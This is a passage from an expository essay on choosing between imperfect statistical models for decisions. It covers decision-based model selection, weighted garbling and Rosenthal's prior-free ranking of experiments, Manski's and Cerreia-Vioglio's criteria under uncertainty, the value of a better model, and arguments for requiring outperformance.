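| No pattern across selections | 1,000 | 70.09 | 68.01 | 69.37 | 68.01 | 69.20 |
| No pattern across selections | 10,000 | 79.93 | 68.07 | 78.45 | 68.07 | 79.91 |
| Close to the simple model | 500 | 35.59 | 45.98 | 37.87 | 45.98 | 45.97 |
| Exactly the simple model | 500 | 51.52 | 56.38 | 53.32 | 56.38 | 56.23 |

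None of the three selection methods was best in every case. The decision-based method did well when the simple model was badly wrong, but earned up to 17.7% less revenue than AIC when the simple model was nearly right. In a second test, on how much stock to order, its costs ranged from 1.4% below the flexible model's to 0.6% above. Cross-validation was riskier, with costs ranging from 3.6% below the flexible model's to 3.9% above.

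The assumption that the flexible model is correct matters more here than in ordinary model selection, because the method uses that model to estimate the payoffs. If the model is wrong, the method eventually finds the action that is best according to the model's estimates, which may not be the best action in reality. When actions don't affect outcomes, as with umbrellas, it is simpler to calculate each model's average payoff on new cases, as with the commuter's diary. When actions do affect outcomes, a trial can compare the models. Den Boer and Sierag cite a 2019 experiment by Feldman and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which a simple choice model predicted purchases less well than the company's machine-learning model but produced much more revenue per visit.

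### Weaker rankings of information

Researchers have also weakened Blackwell's ranking so that it covers more pairs of experiments. The users of an experiment know the true probability of every signal, so these weaker rankings can't compare wrong models as people actually use them, but they can compare the information in two models after recalibration.

In *weighted garbling*, someone who imitates experiment Y with experiment X may give some of X's signals more weight than others. Y is a weighted garbling of X if there are weights γ(x) ≥ 0 and garbling probabilities G(y|x) such that

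Y(y|s) = Σ_x γ(x) G(y|x) X(x|s) in every state s.

A weighted garbling whose weights are all 1 is a garbling in Blackwell's sense. The *size* β of a weighted garbling is the smallest possible value of its largest weight. *Weighted Garbling* proves that the value of X, meaning the payoff it adds over having no signal, is at least 1/β times the value of Y in every decision problem. No larger fraction works for every problem.

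For example, suppose one weather service is right two thirds of the time. Another gives no forecast on half of all days, regardless of the weather, and is right three quarters of the time on the rest. Neither is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. But on half of the days without a forecast, the second service's user could toss a coin to make one. The user would then have forecasts on three quarters of all days, and those forecasts would be right two thirds of the time. The second service is therefore worth at least three quarters as much as the first in every decision.

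With finitely many signals, X ranks at least as high as Y exactly when every belief that Y can produce is an average of beliefs that X can produce. For yes-or-no events, this requires only that X's highest belief be at least as high as Y's and its lowest at least as low. In the earlier comparison of two calibrated systems with equal Brier scores, one forecast 0, 1/2 or 1, and the other about 0.21 or 0.79. The three-valued system ranks higher, with a size of about 1.73, so it is worth at least 58% as much as the other to every user. A user with a threshold of one half gets exactly this minimum. The two-valued system has no such guarantee, because it is worthless to someone with a threshold of 10%, who would act on both of its forecasts.

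This guarantee suits someone who can accept a lower payoff in some decisions but can't accept losing all the benefit. The ranking also suits people who can repeat an experiment many times, as the state changes, before making a single irreversible decision. For example, an employer who interviews many applicants in turn does better with questions that occasionally give a very clear answer than with questions that always give a vague one, if there are enough applicants. By contrast, a doctor who sees each patient once can't wait for a clear signal.

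Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers someone who knows the probability of each signal in each state and sees the signals for an entire population, but doesn't know how common each state is. This person finds every distribution of states that could have produced the observed signals and chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff across them. Experiment X does at least as well as Y in every such problem if and only if the null space of X's table of signal probabilities is contained in that of Y's. This means that any change in the distribution of states that leaves X's signal frequencies unchanged also leaves Y's unchanged.

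Under this ranking, a weather service that is right 70% of the time is as good as one that is right 80% of the time. If the 70% service announces "wet" on 46% of a large number of days, then the share of rainy days, r, satisfies 0.3 + 0.4r = 0.46, so r = 0.4. Users can also calculate r exactly from the 80% service's announcements. Turning the 70% table into the 80% one required a matrix with a negative entry. Blackwell's theorem doesn't allow such a matrix, but Rosenthal's condition does, because users can subtract one frequency from another, which they can't do with individual signals.

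Rosenthal gives an example in which one experiment always reveals whether the state is the first of three but never distinguishes the other two. The second experiment often leaves doubt about a single case, but its signal frequencies reveal how common each state is. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the two experiments, while Rosenthal's condition ranks the second higher. That ranking would suit a health agency that must choose one treatment for everyone, but not a doctor who must diagnose the next patient.

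### Choosing without knowing the truth

For a decision maker who doesn't know the truth, Manski's approach is to compare actions across every state that might be true. Any action that another action matches in every possible state and beats in at least one can be dropped. He thinks there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest, and describes three common criteria:

- maximize the average payoff, using subjective probabilities for the states;
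- maximize the lowest payoff in any state (*maximin*);
- minimize the largest regret in any state (*minimax regret*).

The two coin models from earlier give heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar on heads costs 60 cents, and the decision maker knows only that the true probability of heads is between 0.5 and 0.75.

| | Acting on the 0.45 model | Acting on the 0.9 model |
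|---|---|---|
| Decision | declines | buys |
| Lowest expected payoff | 0¢ | −10¢ |
| Largest regret | 15¢ | 10¢ |
| Average payoff if all probabilities in the range are equally likely | 0¢ | 2.5¢ |

Maximin favours the 0.45 model, and the other two criteria favour the 0.9 model. If the lower end of the range were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the largest regret from buying would rise to 20 cents, and the regret criterion would also favour the 0.45 model. The choice depends on both the criterion and which possible truths the decision maker is willing to rule out. Unlike outperformance, these criteria always produce a choice.

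Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues don't require a list of possible truths. Their decision maker starts from a set Q of models and suspects that all of them are wrong. In the most tractable version of the criterion, the value of an action a is

min_p { E_p[u(a, y)] + λ min_{q in Q} D(p‖q) }.

The criterion takes the minimum over every distribution p, including those outside Q, but penalizes distributions far from all the models. The parameter λ measures how much the decision maker trusts the models, so a low λ means greater fear that they are wrong. As λ grows, distributions outside Q stop mattering, and the criterion becomes maximin over the models in Q. The paper calls a decision maker who uses this limiting criterion *misspecification neutral*.

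For example, someone whose only model gives heads a probability of 0.9 expects a 60-cent ticket to gain 30 cents. With λ = 1, they value the ticket at about 24 cents and buy it. With λ = 0.25, they value it at about −6 cents and decline. They buy only if λ is above about 0.29. This calculation doesn't use the true probability. If that is 0.7, as in the coin example, the more fearful person, with λ = 0.25, misses an average gain of 10 cents.

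The criterion picks actions directly, without choosing one model to act on. But λ has no natural value, and the penalty depends on KL divergence, which can be small for an error that changes the decision and large for one that doesn't. Manski's approach requires a harder judgement about which truths are possible, but it is a judgement about the world rather than about a penalty.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also deal with incomplete rankings. Their decision maker regards one action as clearly better than another only if its value is at least as high under every model in Q. This leaves many pairs of actions unranked. The decision maker must still choose, and so completes the ranking cautiously by giving each action its lowest value across the models.

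### What a better model could be worth

Someone with two unsatisfactory models might consider paying for a third. The difficulty is that they would need to know what the better model says to calculate its value. Eilat and Eliaz (2024), in *Rational Misspecification*, propose an upper limit that doesn't require beliefs about it. For each possible new model that agrees with what the person already knows, they calculate

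regret = the best expected payoff under the new model − the expected payoff of the currently planned action under the new model.

The largest regret is the most that the person should pay for the better model. If the better model costs more than that, it's rational to stay with the worse one.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, so the umbrella commuter carries an umbrella every day and loses 1 a day. A new model would give separate chances of rain for west-wind and east-wind days, which are equally common, so the two chances must average 30%. The commuter gains most if it rains on 60% of west-wind days and no east-wind days. The commuter can then leave the umbrella at home on half of all days, so the new model is worth at most 0.5 a day. A model that might distinguish every wet day from every dry one could be worth up to 0.7 a day. The commuter can reject a wind model that costs 0.6 a day without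 knowing anything else about it.

At a price below the limit, the method does not lead to a clear recommendation. If the chance of rain were 30% under both wind conditions, the model would be worth nothing. The limit also depends on the planned action, which can produce odd results. Eilat and Eliaz analyse a market for consultants who reveal the true effect of a costly action to people with a mistaken causal model. In equilibrium, the only people who hire consultants are those who already make the right choice for the wrong reason.

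### The case for and against requiring outperformance

The main argument for switching only to a model that outperforms the current one is that no user loses, on average. A publisher who replaces model A with model B because B has a better Brier score helps most users but harms those who buy tickets at 5 cents. Other criteria require someone to decide whose losses matter, and that person could pick a scoring rule or a range of thresholds that favours the model they already prefer.

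However, requiring a new model to outperform the old one counts every decision equally, even bets that nobody will face, and counts losses too small to notice. The close football forecast, for example, failed to outperform a much worse one, although switching to it could cost users at most 5 cents per dollar at stake and could gain them 29. A publisher who waited for a forecast that outperformed the old one would probably have kept the worse forecast.

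One compromise is to accept a new model that does slightly worse on some decisions, but these small losses can add up. If A trails B by at most 5 cents on any decision, and B trails C by at most 5 cents, A may trail C by as much as 10 cents. An organization that replaced its model every year under this rule could end up with one much worse than its original, at least for some users. Comparing each new model with the original as well as the latest one would prevent this.

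The requirement makes most sense when people already rely on a model and can't easily switch to another, because a replacement that fails it will leave some of them worse off. It makes less sense for a choice between two new models. Nobody relies on either one yet, and rejecting both because neither outperforms the other would leave everyone without a forecast.
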